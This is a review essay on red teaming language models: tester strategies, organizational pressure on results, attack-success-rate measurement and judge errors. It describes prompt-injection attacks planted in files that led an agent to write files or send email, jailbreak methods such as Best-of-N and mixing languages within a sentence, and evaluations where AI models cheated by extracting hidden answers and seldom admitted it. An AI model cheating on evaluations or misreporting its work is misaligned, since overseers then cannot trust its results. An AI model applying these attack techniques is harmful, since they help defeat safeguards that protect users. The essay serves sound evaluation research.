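Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed got ideas from one another. They used Twitter, Reddit and chat groups, and professional red teamers from different companies shared an invitation-only group. One interviewee guessed that "maybe at most like a dozen people" were active in the Twitter discussions, and compared the exchange to improvised comedy, in which everyone keeps playing with the same idea. Sharing saves time but makes separate tests less independent than they look. If five teams get their ideas from the same dozen people and all find nothing on some topic, this is closer to one negative result than to five.

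Academic researchers often reuse whole datasets, as ten of the 22 participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did. Sometimes little else was available, and sometimes they needed to compare a new method fairly with earlier papers that had used the same data. These reasons are sensible, but the tests then rely on the idea of harm held by the dataset's makers. Two participants drew harmful requests from AdvBench, a 2023 set of 500 attack strings whose makers defined harm as a breach of the model's own safety constraints. Another used BeaverTails, which sorts questions into 14 categories of harm. If the makers of AdvBench overlooked a kind of harm, any dataset drawn entirely from AdvBench will lack it too.

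Each reuse can narrow the range further. One participant who sampled from existing data mostly took prompts about illegal acts, which he considered the most important and straightforward, and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities. The participant who used BeaverTails found more than 100 harmful actions in it, but most were rewordings of the same few. Another participant considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks. That argument holds only if the taxonomy is complete, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely questioned whether it was.

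One participant did question the test set he had borrowed. He removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, which is widely used, because the labels didn't match his understanding of a copyright violation. His doubt was reasonable, since he and another participant both found it hard to say whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has infringed copyright. But his attack success rate is now based on a different set of prompts from everyone else's. If his paper doesn't mention the change, readers will compare his rate with other HarmBench results without knowing that the prompts differ.

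Testers also use this kind of judgment when they make a new dataset. One team testing for social stigmas asked people for examples, read the literature, and kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another participant fixed 22 categories before testing began, which makes results easy to compare but can miss a harm that nobody expected. A third collected real conversations and then sorted them into six types. This can catch unexpected harms, but someone else might have sorted the conversations differently.

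### Deciding when to stop

Testers have much less to say about when to stop. Inie and colleagues report that their interviewees had no clear rule and stopped when the output was "good enough," which depended on their goal. Professionals were looking for ways the model fails, whereas hobbyists often just wanted it to follow their instructions. Some interviewees had rules for giving up on a single conversation, but none offered one for giving up on a topic. One explained that once a model starts putting werewolves in a story, the only remedy is to go back to a point before they appeared.

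If red teaming is a search through all possible text, it has no natural end. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that "you can never say this is representative," because new attacks keep appearing, and that testers can only cover as much as possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair until a system resists a wide range of attacks. Their goal, borrowed from computer security, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. This would be a good stopping rule if a team could estimate both amounts, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe doing so.

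Testers can decide when to stop more easily if the question is narrow. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team wrote prompts that left people's gender open, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and sent each one 50 times. Because the team was measuring how often something happened, it could set the number of tries beforehand. A tester looking for an unknown fault can't do that, and often has to stop because of money or release dates. Jasmine, an industry practitioner, told Singh and colleagues that her team does full red teaming only for major releases because of the cost and the delay.

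A tester who reports no findings may have tried every idea she had, or she may have got bored and stopped after 20 minutes.

### What testers can and cannot put into words

Testers can explain some parts of each strategy but not others. The division below is an interpretation of what people told the researchers, as none of the four works sorts the strategies this way.

| Strategy | What testers can state | What they find hard to state |
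|---|---|---|
| Following a weak answer | Start mildly, ask for more, return to whatever gave way | How they recognize that an answer is weak |
| Reframing | Dozens of named techniques | Which one will suit this model today |
| Using outside knowledge | The facts that show an answer is wrong | Why an accurate answer still feels wrong |
| Borrowing | Where a prompt or dataset came from | Why one borrowed idea seemed worth adapting |
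| Stopping | The time or money available | Why a line of attack seemed exhausted |

One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said that much of his skill was "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work." Another rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool is for. He preferred to speak of a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. Both were describing tacit strategies they use, but a beginner could learn almost nothing from these descriptions about what to do.

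The man who made snap judgments could explain much of his method when pressed. He wrote each prompt as though for a diligent person with a high-school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions, then looked for problems in the result and worked backwards to fix each one. A beginner could follow those steps. But the man couldn't explain how he chose where to start, and a researcher would probably learn more about that by watching him make 50 choices than by asking him again.

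Some of what testers know looks tacit only because they haven't recorded it. Most interviewees had no organized way to keep their prompts or the model's answers, and many thought they should have one. One described his notes as "a jumbled mess." Better notes would let testers recover a forgotten prompt but wouldn't explain why they had a hunch.

Worked examples can come closer to conveying a tester's hunches. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that some judgments need emotional intelligence, including whether an answer makes the tester uncomfortable. But they are also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on written guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky behavior, and list possible harms by severity. A tester who can't define a cold reply to a grieving user may still be able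 to pick one out of six. Polanyi's medical student learns in a similar way at the bedside. Examples won't teach the whole skill, but they should make testers' judgments more alike.

### Whether the strategies work as well as testers say

An interviewer asked one tester whether any model could eventually be provoked into misbehaving. He said yes, and added that he was trying to "think of any time we've not been able to succeed."

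He may have been right. Models in early 2023 were easy to break, and the interviewees demonstrated attacks on screen. But there are good reasons not to treat his answer as a measurement. Inie and colleagues had sought out people known for successful jailbreaks. Most of them kept no organized records to check their memories against, and successes make better stories than refusals. Some also changed the goal along the way. One hobbyist tried to get a fight scene out of a model and was delighted when it wrote two characters discussing their feelings and hugging instead, which would count as a failed attempt in a test.

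Persistence can also make a poor strategy look good. If a prompt works one time in 20 and each try is independent, a tester who regenerates the answer 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). She can truthfully report that the prompt broke the model, even though it failed on most tries. Judging a strategy requires knowing the number of attempts, which is what people are least likely to remember.

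Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to guard against what they call "idealized recall." They read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions beforehand, based their questions on them, and asked about difficulties and limitations. This makes it harder for participants to invent a tidier version of events. It helps less with failures, because published papers are already a selection of what worked. The researchers also considered observation and recognized that it could reveal tacit skill, but they expected it to show less about people's reasons. Academic teams, like companies, also keep unpublished work confidential.

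The Microsoft paper has a similar gap. Three of its five case studies describe attacks that worked, and the other two describe what the team tried but not how often the product failed. A useful exception elsewhere in the paper is the team's test of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models had received safety training only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages, so switching languages would have done little to help a tester get past the safeguards.

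Meanwhile, a participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommended splitting a sentence into phrases and putting each in a different language, to attack models that are safe in any single language. Both reports could be true, since mixing languages differs from switching between them and the models may have been different. But neither gives the number of attempts and successes, so a team with little time left can't tell from them whether to spend it on languages.

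## How employers, clients and checklists narrow the search

The people who run and pay for a test limit how far testers can pursue their strategies. The most detailed evidence on these limits comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study in China of 17 people who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Of the 15 in the main study, six worked inside technology companies, five in universities, two for firms that sell red teaming and two on government projects. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. Managers often give junior testers orders without explaining them, so the interviews are better evidence of what managers asked for than of why. Ren and colleagues didn't publish the written plans for these tests, so any account of what a plan would have shown is a reconstruction.

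### Pressure to let the defenders win

Some companies run a test as a contest between a red team, which attacks the system, and a blue team, which defends it and often includes its developers. A tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that his boss implied at the start of one such test that the testers shouldn't be too harsh, and on the fifth day hinted that the blue team should win, because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on." On one government project this tester described, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

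A written plan would have named the two teams, the targets and the dates, and if the defenders held out, the report would have recorded that. Outside readers could not have told whether the system was strong or the testers had eased off. A hint like this is especially hard to allow for because it doesn't rule out any particular topic. A tester might give up one attempt earlier than usual, or describe a serious fault as minor. Ren and colleagues don't say whether the team did as the boss wanted, so their account is evidence of pressure but not of a changed result.

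In another case, leaders stopped the attacks outright. A 22-year-old outsourced tester and his colleagues were working on weather prediction software. They generated fake disaster warnings with some entertaining touches, which leaders thought might do well as social media promotion. The team also got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system, and the defenders could not fix the hole. The leaders, who the tester said "want the blue team to win," were furious and ordered a halt.

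The plan for this test would have listed weather software as a target without indicating that testing ended early. The leaders knew about the sensors, but nobody learned what else the testers could have reached through the same back door.

The order may have been right, though. If people were relying on those sensors for forecasts, a sensible client would stop the attack and let the team continue on a copy. Ren and colleagues don't say whether the sensors were in live use, and they describe the angry people as leaders in one passage and clients in another. The tester was guessing at the motive, but he recalled several leaders hinting that the team's approach was "unsustainable," which suggests a concern other than public safety.

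### Testing from a list of keywords

Sometimes the test plan itself limits what testers look for. One interviewee worked for a social media platform whose bot writes comments under users' posts. His group of four received a list of banned keywords and divided it among themselves. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the keywords on the list. A risk management expert who tested a government chatbot had a longer list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

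These testers followed their instructions, but their plan could miss harmful answers even though it would look thorough on paper, with thousands of terms and a result for each. A comment that mocks a grieving user or a polite suggestion to stop taking a medicine may contain no banned word. Working through the list also takes up time in which testers might notice such problems. The expert's team had ten members. If they shared 4,500 terms equally and spent two minutes on each, every tester would need 15 hours to try one prompt per term, without following up any odd answers.

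A list like this is useful because the operator needs to know whether the system produces banned terms, and can run the same list again after each update. It becomes a problem when a company treats a clean result as evidence of safety in general. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained why a company might do no more than regulators notice. She said hers would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

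### Skipping old attacks and following familiar paths

The risk expert also described a manager who told testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any strategy that someone had documented online. A plan might record this as encouragement to be creative, or not record it at all if the manager only said it aloud. The report would then list new attacks, and readers would assume that the well-known ones had failed, when nobody had tried them.

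Published attacks are still worth testing, because casual troublemakers will try them first and available fixes aren't always installed, as Microsoft's team found with its outdated video component. The manager had a point, though, since published techniques do go out of date and testers' time is expensive. Software could run a collection of known attacks at little cost before the testers try to come up with new ones.

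Ren and colleagues add that defenders who see a list of risks before the test often strengthen the system against those risks. This benefits users, but good results on the listed risks are then weak evidence of how the system handles risks missing from the list.

Working closely with developers can narrow what testers look for, even if nobody tells them to. One participant explained that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs connected with the training, fall into the defenders' traps and become less creative. An in-house team's detailed knowledge of the system, though apparently an advantage, could therefore lead it to miss faults that have little to do with training, such as an accurate answer that users misread. Ren and colleagues apply the participant's comment to internal employees, but he was a university researcher, so he may have been describing other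 people's work. His comment fits what practitioners told Singh and colleagues about testers who know a system too well.

Experts can leave a similar gap when they stand in for users. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, and their questionnaires were sound by clinical standards. Users often found the questionnaires confusing or unsatisfying when they came from an AI, and the company ended up using shorter ones.

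### Late tests and homemade material

Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and may delay the launch, so managers have the most reason to resist the most serious findings. A plan normally gives the test date, but readers also need the launch date to judge how much could still change.

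One tester's team worked on an app that lets customers try on clothes and makeup virtually. They simulated crowds of users flooding the system with commands and awkward questions, and tested it on weak networks. At first the results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put everyone under pressure. It was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But the director presumably couldn't waive Apple's standards, whereas the leaders in the weather case could end the test. Outside requirements can narrow a search, as the keyword lists did, but they can also make findings harder to ignore.

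Better software might help small teams do more before a deadline. Eleven of the 15 interviewees in the main study had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. These complaints may be out of date, since testing agents have improved quickly.

The tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win needed large amounts of misinformation to see how a model would cope with it. His scripts could collect plenty from the web, but few examples were convincing. He realized that ChatGPT could rewrite one item in many ways without making it worse. The whole team adopted the method, and he said that the red team eventually began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

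Ren and colleagues give no count of faults before and after the change, so the only evidence of the benefit is his account. A hundred versions of one false story would normally add little coverage, much like the thirty near-identical questions to the pharmacy chatbot. In this test, though, the volume was part of the attack, and rewriting the story produced that volume. A report on such a test should give the number of original items as well as the total.

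### Whether strain changes what testers look for

Red teaming can mean spending hours on violence, abuse or racism, which some people prefer to avoid. One of the two women in the study said that men at first did most of her team's work on AI-generated pornography. Those who said it made them uncomfortable moved to other tasks or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and gradually gave them all of this work.

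In this case distress changed who did the testing. Nobody compared the faults the two groups found, so it is unknown whether the findings changed too. The men who left probably took some tacit strategies with them, but the women may have noticed harms the men had missed.

Gillespie and colleagues list several ways to protect testers, including letting them opt out or choose topics they can tolerate. These rules are humane, but they affect coverage. If nine out of ten testers decline to work on child abuse, the report's conclusions on that topic come from one person's work, and readers can't tell unless the report gives the hours spent on each topic. Gillespie and colleagues also point out that salaried employees may not be able to refuse. A reluctant employee could satisfy the protocol with a few half-hearted prompts, and the log would make it look as if the model had done well on that topic.

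There is a little evidence that people do hold back. In *Locating Risk* (2025), an interview study of 23 people who design crowd tasks with sensitive content, one designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. The designer could only infer the reason, and just nine of the 23 had ever asked workers for adversarial prompts. Others worried that warnings might bias the results, or that extensive screening and disclosure would shrink the pool of workers. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that platforms give crowdworkers few ways to anticipate or avoid a distressing task.

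*AURA* (2024), a study of people who moderate, label or red team harmful content, gives a more direct account. In 2023, it surveyed only nine testers and interviewed seven. One tester liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this." But a tester who only runs the list won't find anything outside it. The study also found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves, which gives skilled testers a reason to stick to the list.

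Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that looking after testers could also lead to better findings. They note that traumatized journalists may get stuck on a few aspects of a story, and that persistent, uncontrollable stress can make people less creative. Red teaming depends on creativity, so distressed testers might miss faults. Each step is plausible, but they leave the effect on discoveries to future research. They also note that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their tasks, so distress isn't universal.

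So far, the effect of distress on findings has only been inferred. An organizer with good logs could compare each tester's finding rate in the first and last hours of a session, but it would be hard to tell a tired tester from one who had run out of ideas.

### Limits with good reasons

Many limits are legitimate. A client can forbid attacks on equipment that people depend on, a lawyer can stop testers from generating images that are illegal to possess, and budgets are finite. Some limits also make results easier to compare, and Feffer and colleagues treat limits on human testers as controls for consistency and fairness. In a competition, for example, a common deadline stops one entrant from winning just by working an extra week.

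All of these restrict where testers may look or how long they may take, but the boss who wanted the blue team to win was trying to decide the result. A company could report that it did not test the live sensors because people rely on them, and readers could take the gap into account. It could hardly report that it had asked the testers to go easy on the developers. Managers could test their own instructions by asking whether the report could disclose them. A keyword list would pass if the report called the exercise a check for banned terms. The order to skip documented attacks could also pass if the report admitted that nobody had tried them, though readers might wonder why.

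### Whether the same happens elsewhere

Seventeen interviews can show that this kind of pressure exists but not how common it is. Ren and colleagues recruited interviewees through social platforms and personal contacts. The two most dramatic stories came from testers at outsourcing firms, who may depend more on pleasing a client than salaried staff do. Keyword lists compiled by government agencies also reflect conditions in China. A tester at an American laboratory might have a similar story about a boss but could break a non-disclosure agreement by telling it.

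Time pressure seems to be more widespread. One tester interviewed for *AURA* said the company was shipping so many features that the team's weekly review sessions were always overbooked. Several of the designers in *Locating Risk*, all but one of whom worked in the United States, thought careful screening slowed their projects down.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published an essay about it in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's view of the pace deserves weight because he worked on so many launches, but his complaint is general and doesn't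 establish that anyone at OpenAI narrowed a particular test.

Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that Robinson wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." Extra time would help testers follow up odd answers and give developers a chance to fix the problems testers find. Planning alone might not help much, since the team testing the government chatbot already had a plan with more than four thousand entries.

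## How a finding is judged and counted

After testers collect suspicious answers, someone has to decide which of them are findings, and that decision can greatly change the total. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used software to search for attacks on an AI agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent could read files, send email and run commands, and the researchers had planted malicious instructions in some of the files. A detector raised an alarm whenever the agent's behavior looked dangerous, which happened 26 times in one three-minute run.

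Bhatt and colleagues call every alarm a finding, but they count it as a real attack only if it meets three conditions: an untrusted source contained a malicious instruction, the agent took a dangerous action immediately afterwards, and the action succeeded. Five of the 26 alarms met all three. All five were of one type, in which the agent followed planted instructions to write a file or send an email. A tester could accurately report this run as 26 findings, five attacks or one kind of fault.

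| Search method | Alarms | Real attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enhanced testing agent | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Three testing agents with different strategies | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Targeted prompts alone | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus points alone | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The enhanced agent raised more alarms and found more attacks than the group of three, but the group found more types of attack. If one repair would stop all five of the enhanced agent's attacks, the developer learns more from the group. In the last row, the software earned bonus points for behavior that the researchers expected to lead to attacks. It raised more alarms than the targeted prompts did but found no real attacks.

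Each row comes from a single random starting point, and elsewhere in the study, changing only the starting point moved the number of alarms from zero to 16, so the table is poor evidence about which method is best. The gap between alarms and attacks is more reliable, since 70 to 90 percent of alarms were false across the experiments. The strict check probably also missed some attacks, because it would not count a case where an agent read a planted instruction and obeyed it several steps later.

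### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate adds a denominator, which makes it look more comparable than a raw count. Suppose a tester has a list of *n* harmful requests, P₁ to Pₙ, and sends each one once to a system L. A judge J returns 1 if the answer counts as a success and 0 if it doesn't. Then

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ); Pᵢ)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this number is only an estimate. People want to know the true probability of success, α, over the whole range of requests that matter, with success judged as an expert would judge it using the relevant policy. The list stands in for that range of requests, and the judge stands in for the expert. Similarly, doctors care about survival among the patients in a drug trial mainly because it suggests how later patients will do.

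Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good estimate of its own probability. To make the probabilities explicit, they want every study to state what counts as success, which range of harmful goals it covers, and what access and resources the attacker has.

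Few published rates meet all of these conditions. A conclusion drawn from comparing rates that don't meet them may still be correct, but the rates alone don't justify it. The conditions matter much less when testers only want to show that a fault exists.

### One try or fifty

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in many studies, the "attack success rate" is the share of goals that an attacker achieved, however many attacks each goal took. The name could lead readers to think it is the share of attacks that worked.

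Retries can inflate a reported rate and make a poor strategy look good. Suppose each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.02. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A tester who tries each request once will report a rate of around 2 percent, while a colleague who tries each request 50 times and records only whether any attempt worked will report about 64 percent for the same system. The lower rate is a fair guide to what a casual user might encounter, and the higher rate to what a persistent attacker could get. Readers can't tell which rate they have if nobody recorded the retries.

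Readers can't convert a one-try success rate into a 50-try rate, or the reverse, without a record of every attempt at every request. If every request works 2 percent of the time, the 50-try rate is about 64 percent. If half the requests never work and the other half work 4 percent of the time, the one-try rate is still 2 percent, but the 50-try rate is only about 44 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, succeeded on 89 percent of requests, compared with 31 percent for GCG, an established attack. But their method produced 392 answers per request and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, while GCG produced only one answer. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working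 at least once.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the one-try rate stayed near 20 percent under most settings. The share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, so most of the apparent advantage came from repetition. They also sent 160 requests to one of the models 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83 percent of the requests worked at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88 percent for its best method on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. The 83 percent came from a very random setting, which a finished product might not allow, but researchers could easily use the same baseline, and a new jailbreak that doesn't beat it isn't much of an advance.

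Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. The adult content category included a request for tips on using dating apps and a question about how paid websites structure their subscriptions. Of the ten requests under political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Yet the study that created the list had presented a success rate above 80 percent in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models. The 83 percent figure also includes answers to harmless questions. It works as a baseline for other methods tested on the same list, but it is a weak measure of how dangerous the model is.

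### When the judge is wrong

The simplest automated judge is a list of keywords. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes searching the logs of a cybersecurity test for refusals with the keywords "dangerous," "not able" and "sorry." The search found a few refusals but missed clear ones that used other words, especially because different generations of models refuse differently. If a red-teaming exercise counts every answer without such a keyword as a success, each missed refusal becomes a false finding.

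Dubois and colleagues had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. The model's labels matched a researcher's on 99 percent of 400 samples. The team still had to widen one definition, because some of the tested models gave up and blamed the task without openly refusing.

Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, but models are much worse at judging harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested model judges on 596 answers that people had already labeled. At the error rates it reports, for every 100 answers that people considered harmful, a specialized classifier would catch about 97 but also flag about 19 harmless ones. Of three general chat models acting as judges, the best would catch 65 and the worst only six. The same answers could therefore produce a high or low attack success rate, depending on the judge. Adding harmless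 framing around an unchanged harmful answer also reversed the chat models' verdicts at least 57 percent of the time. Much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start, so such a judge could rate a model as safe when it apologizes and then complies.

Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make one look safer. If α is the true probability of success, the expected rate is

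E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks really succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. Suppose it catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures on system A, but catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent on system B. The expected rates are then 46 percent for A and 60 percent for B, although the systems are equally vulnerable.

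Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. A developer comparing two versions of its own model also needs the judge's errors reported for each version, even if it uses the same requests, number of tries and judge for both, because the new version may phrase its refusals differently.

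The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways, then balanced part of the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The judges did only slightly better than guessing. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

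Comparing the judges to a coin flip is a little unfair. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which saved the money it would have taken to label thousands of obvious refusals but left out most of the easy cases. A judge that performs badly on this sample might do quite well on everything a chatbot produces. But a success rate counts flagged answers, so errors among them matter most to anyone reading that rate.

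An answer can also sound harmful but be useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or impractical instructions, and other work in which models gave deceptive answers that merely sounded dangerous. Its human labelers rated whether the model complied, regardless of whether the instructions would work, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. This is a sensible way to test whether a model's safeguards held, but measuring how much help an attacker would get requires someone who can tell whether the code runs or the chemistry works.

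Different experts may still apply different standards. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming constructs harm through its choices of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than simply discovering it. Their argument is more convincing when the question is whether a joke is insulting than when it is whether a dose is lethal. In both cases, the judge's accuracy is meaningless until somebody writes down what the judge should look for.

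### Earning credit from the scoring rule

Judges' mistakes inflate an attack method's success rate more when the method gets many tries. Best-of-N, for example, makes small random changes to the characters in a request and keeps trying until the judge flags an answer as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* allowed it up to 10,000 tries per request, and each try gave the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful.

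Best-of-N can end on a false success, though it wasn't designed to fool judges, because it stops as soon as the judge flags an answer as successful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. This makes it more likely that at least one is genuine, though someone still has to check which.

People can exploit a scoring rule more deliberately. Suppose a judge awards a point for each dangerous detail in an answer and calls ten points a success. A tester can ask for enormously long answers until ten details turn up, even if nobody could follow the result as instructions. Payment per finding lets a tester get paid repeatedly for the same fault, as the pharmacy tester did with the thirty medicines. An organizer could pay for distinct faults instead, but then someone has to decide which faults are distinct, and testers will dispute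 those decisions.

AI agents exploit scoring rules too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50 percent chance of success, measuring the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

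| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even under the single rule of discarding cheating attempts, its 95 percent interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

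Other tests have shown much less distortion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs for cheating in 2025 and found that it had produced a successful solution in at least 0.3 percent of logs on one cybersecurity benchmark and at least 0.1 percent on a programming benchmark. These are minimums, and METR tested a later model on different tasks, so the figures don't establish a trend, but they suggest that an organizer can't use another test's cheating rate to correct its own results.

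All of these tests measured ability, but a testing agent that earns a reward for successful attacks has a similar opportunity to cheat. It could earn the reward by finding an input that confuses the judge without getting past the target's safeguards. Asking the agent afterwards is unlikely to establish whether it did this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. When AISI asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

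### Reading the transcripts

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. It knows of no cheating in its published results, although undetected cheating is hard to rule out. Reading transcripts can also reveal problems nobody was looking for, as it did in AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. AISI had run nine models ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The usual summary would have been the share of tasks each model solved at least once.

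The team read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and found that one model, which AISI calls B4, often submitted refusals through the "submit" tool it was supposed to use for its answers. The team then counted messages across all the transcripts and found that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95 percent of its messages were some version of an apology and a refusal. Over 710 attempts, it called the submit tool about 60,000 times.

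AISI couldn't say whether the model B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. The headline score counted refusals as inability, but an attacker who got past them might find the model capable. AISI doesn't give a corrected score, but the refusals change what conclusion the original score can support. In red teaming, the equivalent mistake would make a system look safer than it is. If a tester's software crashes or sends garbled requests, the failed attempts look like successful defenses in a summary.

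Many of AISI's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, so reading all of them was impractical. Dubois and colleagues, many of whom work at AISI, suggest reading a varied sample that includes suspiciously quick successes, borderline scores and extra examples from rare but important categories. They also recommend checking some transcripts that the automated judge did not flag. A red team that reviews only flagged transcripts can remove false findings but will not find the real ones the judge missed.

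### Estimating how much the testers missed

Even a perfect judge can assess only the answers that testers obtained. If two testers search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults neither has found. Ecologists use this method, known as Lincoln–Petersen, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have adapted it to estimate how many defects reviewers missed in a program or document.

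As an illustration, suppose one tester finds 20 distinct faults, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The first tester found a third of the second tester's faults. If she also found a third of all the faults that exist, there must be about 60 in total:

N ≈ (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Suppose one tester finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with five found by both. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 of an estimated (20 × 15) / 5 = 60 faults, so about half remain undiscovered. If they exchange tips during the test and the overlap rises to ten, the estimate falls to (20 × 15) / 10 = 30, of which they have found 25. The system then seems to have only five undiscovered faults, although nobody has repaired anything and the testers have found fewer faults between them.

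The calculation assumes that the set of faults stays the same during the test, that testers search independently, and that every fault is equally easy to find. Red teaming often violates all three assumptions. Developers patch systems during testing, and the testers Inie and colleagues interviewed got many of their ideas from the same online groups. Some faults are much easier to find than others, so two testers will tend to find the same easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. If an organizer assigns them different topics, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

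The independence problem is extreme when testing agents share a method. When Bhatt and colleagues increased the number of agents from 20 to 100, the agents found more attacks, 54 in all, but still only four types. An overlap estimate based on those types would indicate only that this method had almost no new types left to find. A person or a different program might still discover a fifth.

The estimate also depends on earlier decisions about which findings are real and which describe the same fault. If five of the findings reported only by the first tester and five reported only by the second are false alarms, the corrected lists have 15 and ten entries with five in common, and the estimate drops from 60 to 30. If the pharmacist decides that one more pair of findings in the original lists describes the same fault, the overlap rises from five to six and the estimate falls to 50. If she instead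 decides that one of the five original matches was a mistake, the estimate rises to 75.

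## Records from crowd work, public exercises and competitions

Organizers of crowd work, conference events and prize competitions often publish some of their instructions and logs, so outsiders can compare the instructions with what testers did. In some of these exercises, a small share of the testers produced most of the attempts or the most widely useful attacks, and anyone repeating such a test with different people needs to know why.

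### Paid by the conversation

Anthropic's 2022 exercise left an unusually full record, though the models it tested are long out of date. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Workers didn't know which of several models they were attacking. They briefly described their plan before each conversation and rated their own success from 0 to 4 afterwards. By their own account, they succeeded about 35 percent of the time.

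Few records include a plan that the tester wrote before starting. Such a plan lets an analyst check whether the tester followed it or changed course after seeing the model's answers. Ganguli and colleagues used their testers' plans more narrowly, to estimate how harmful each tester's intentions were.

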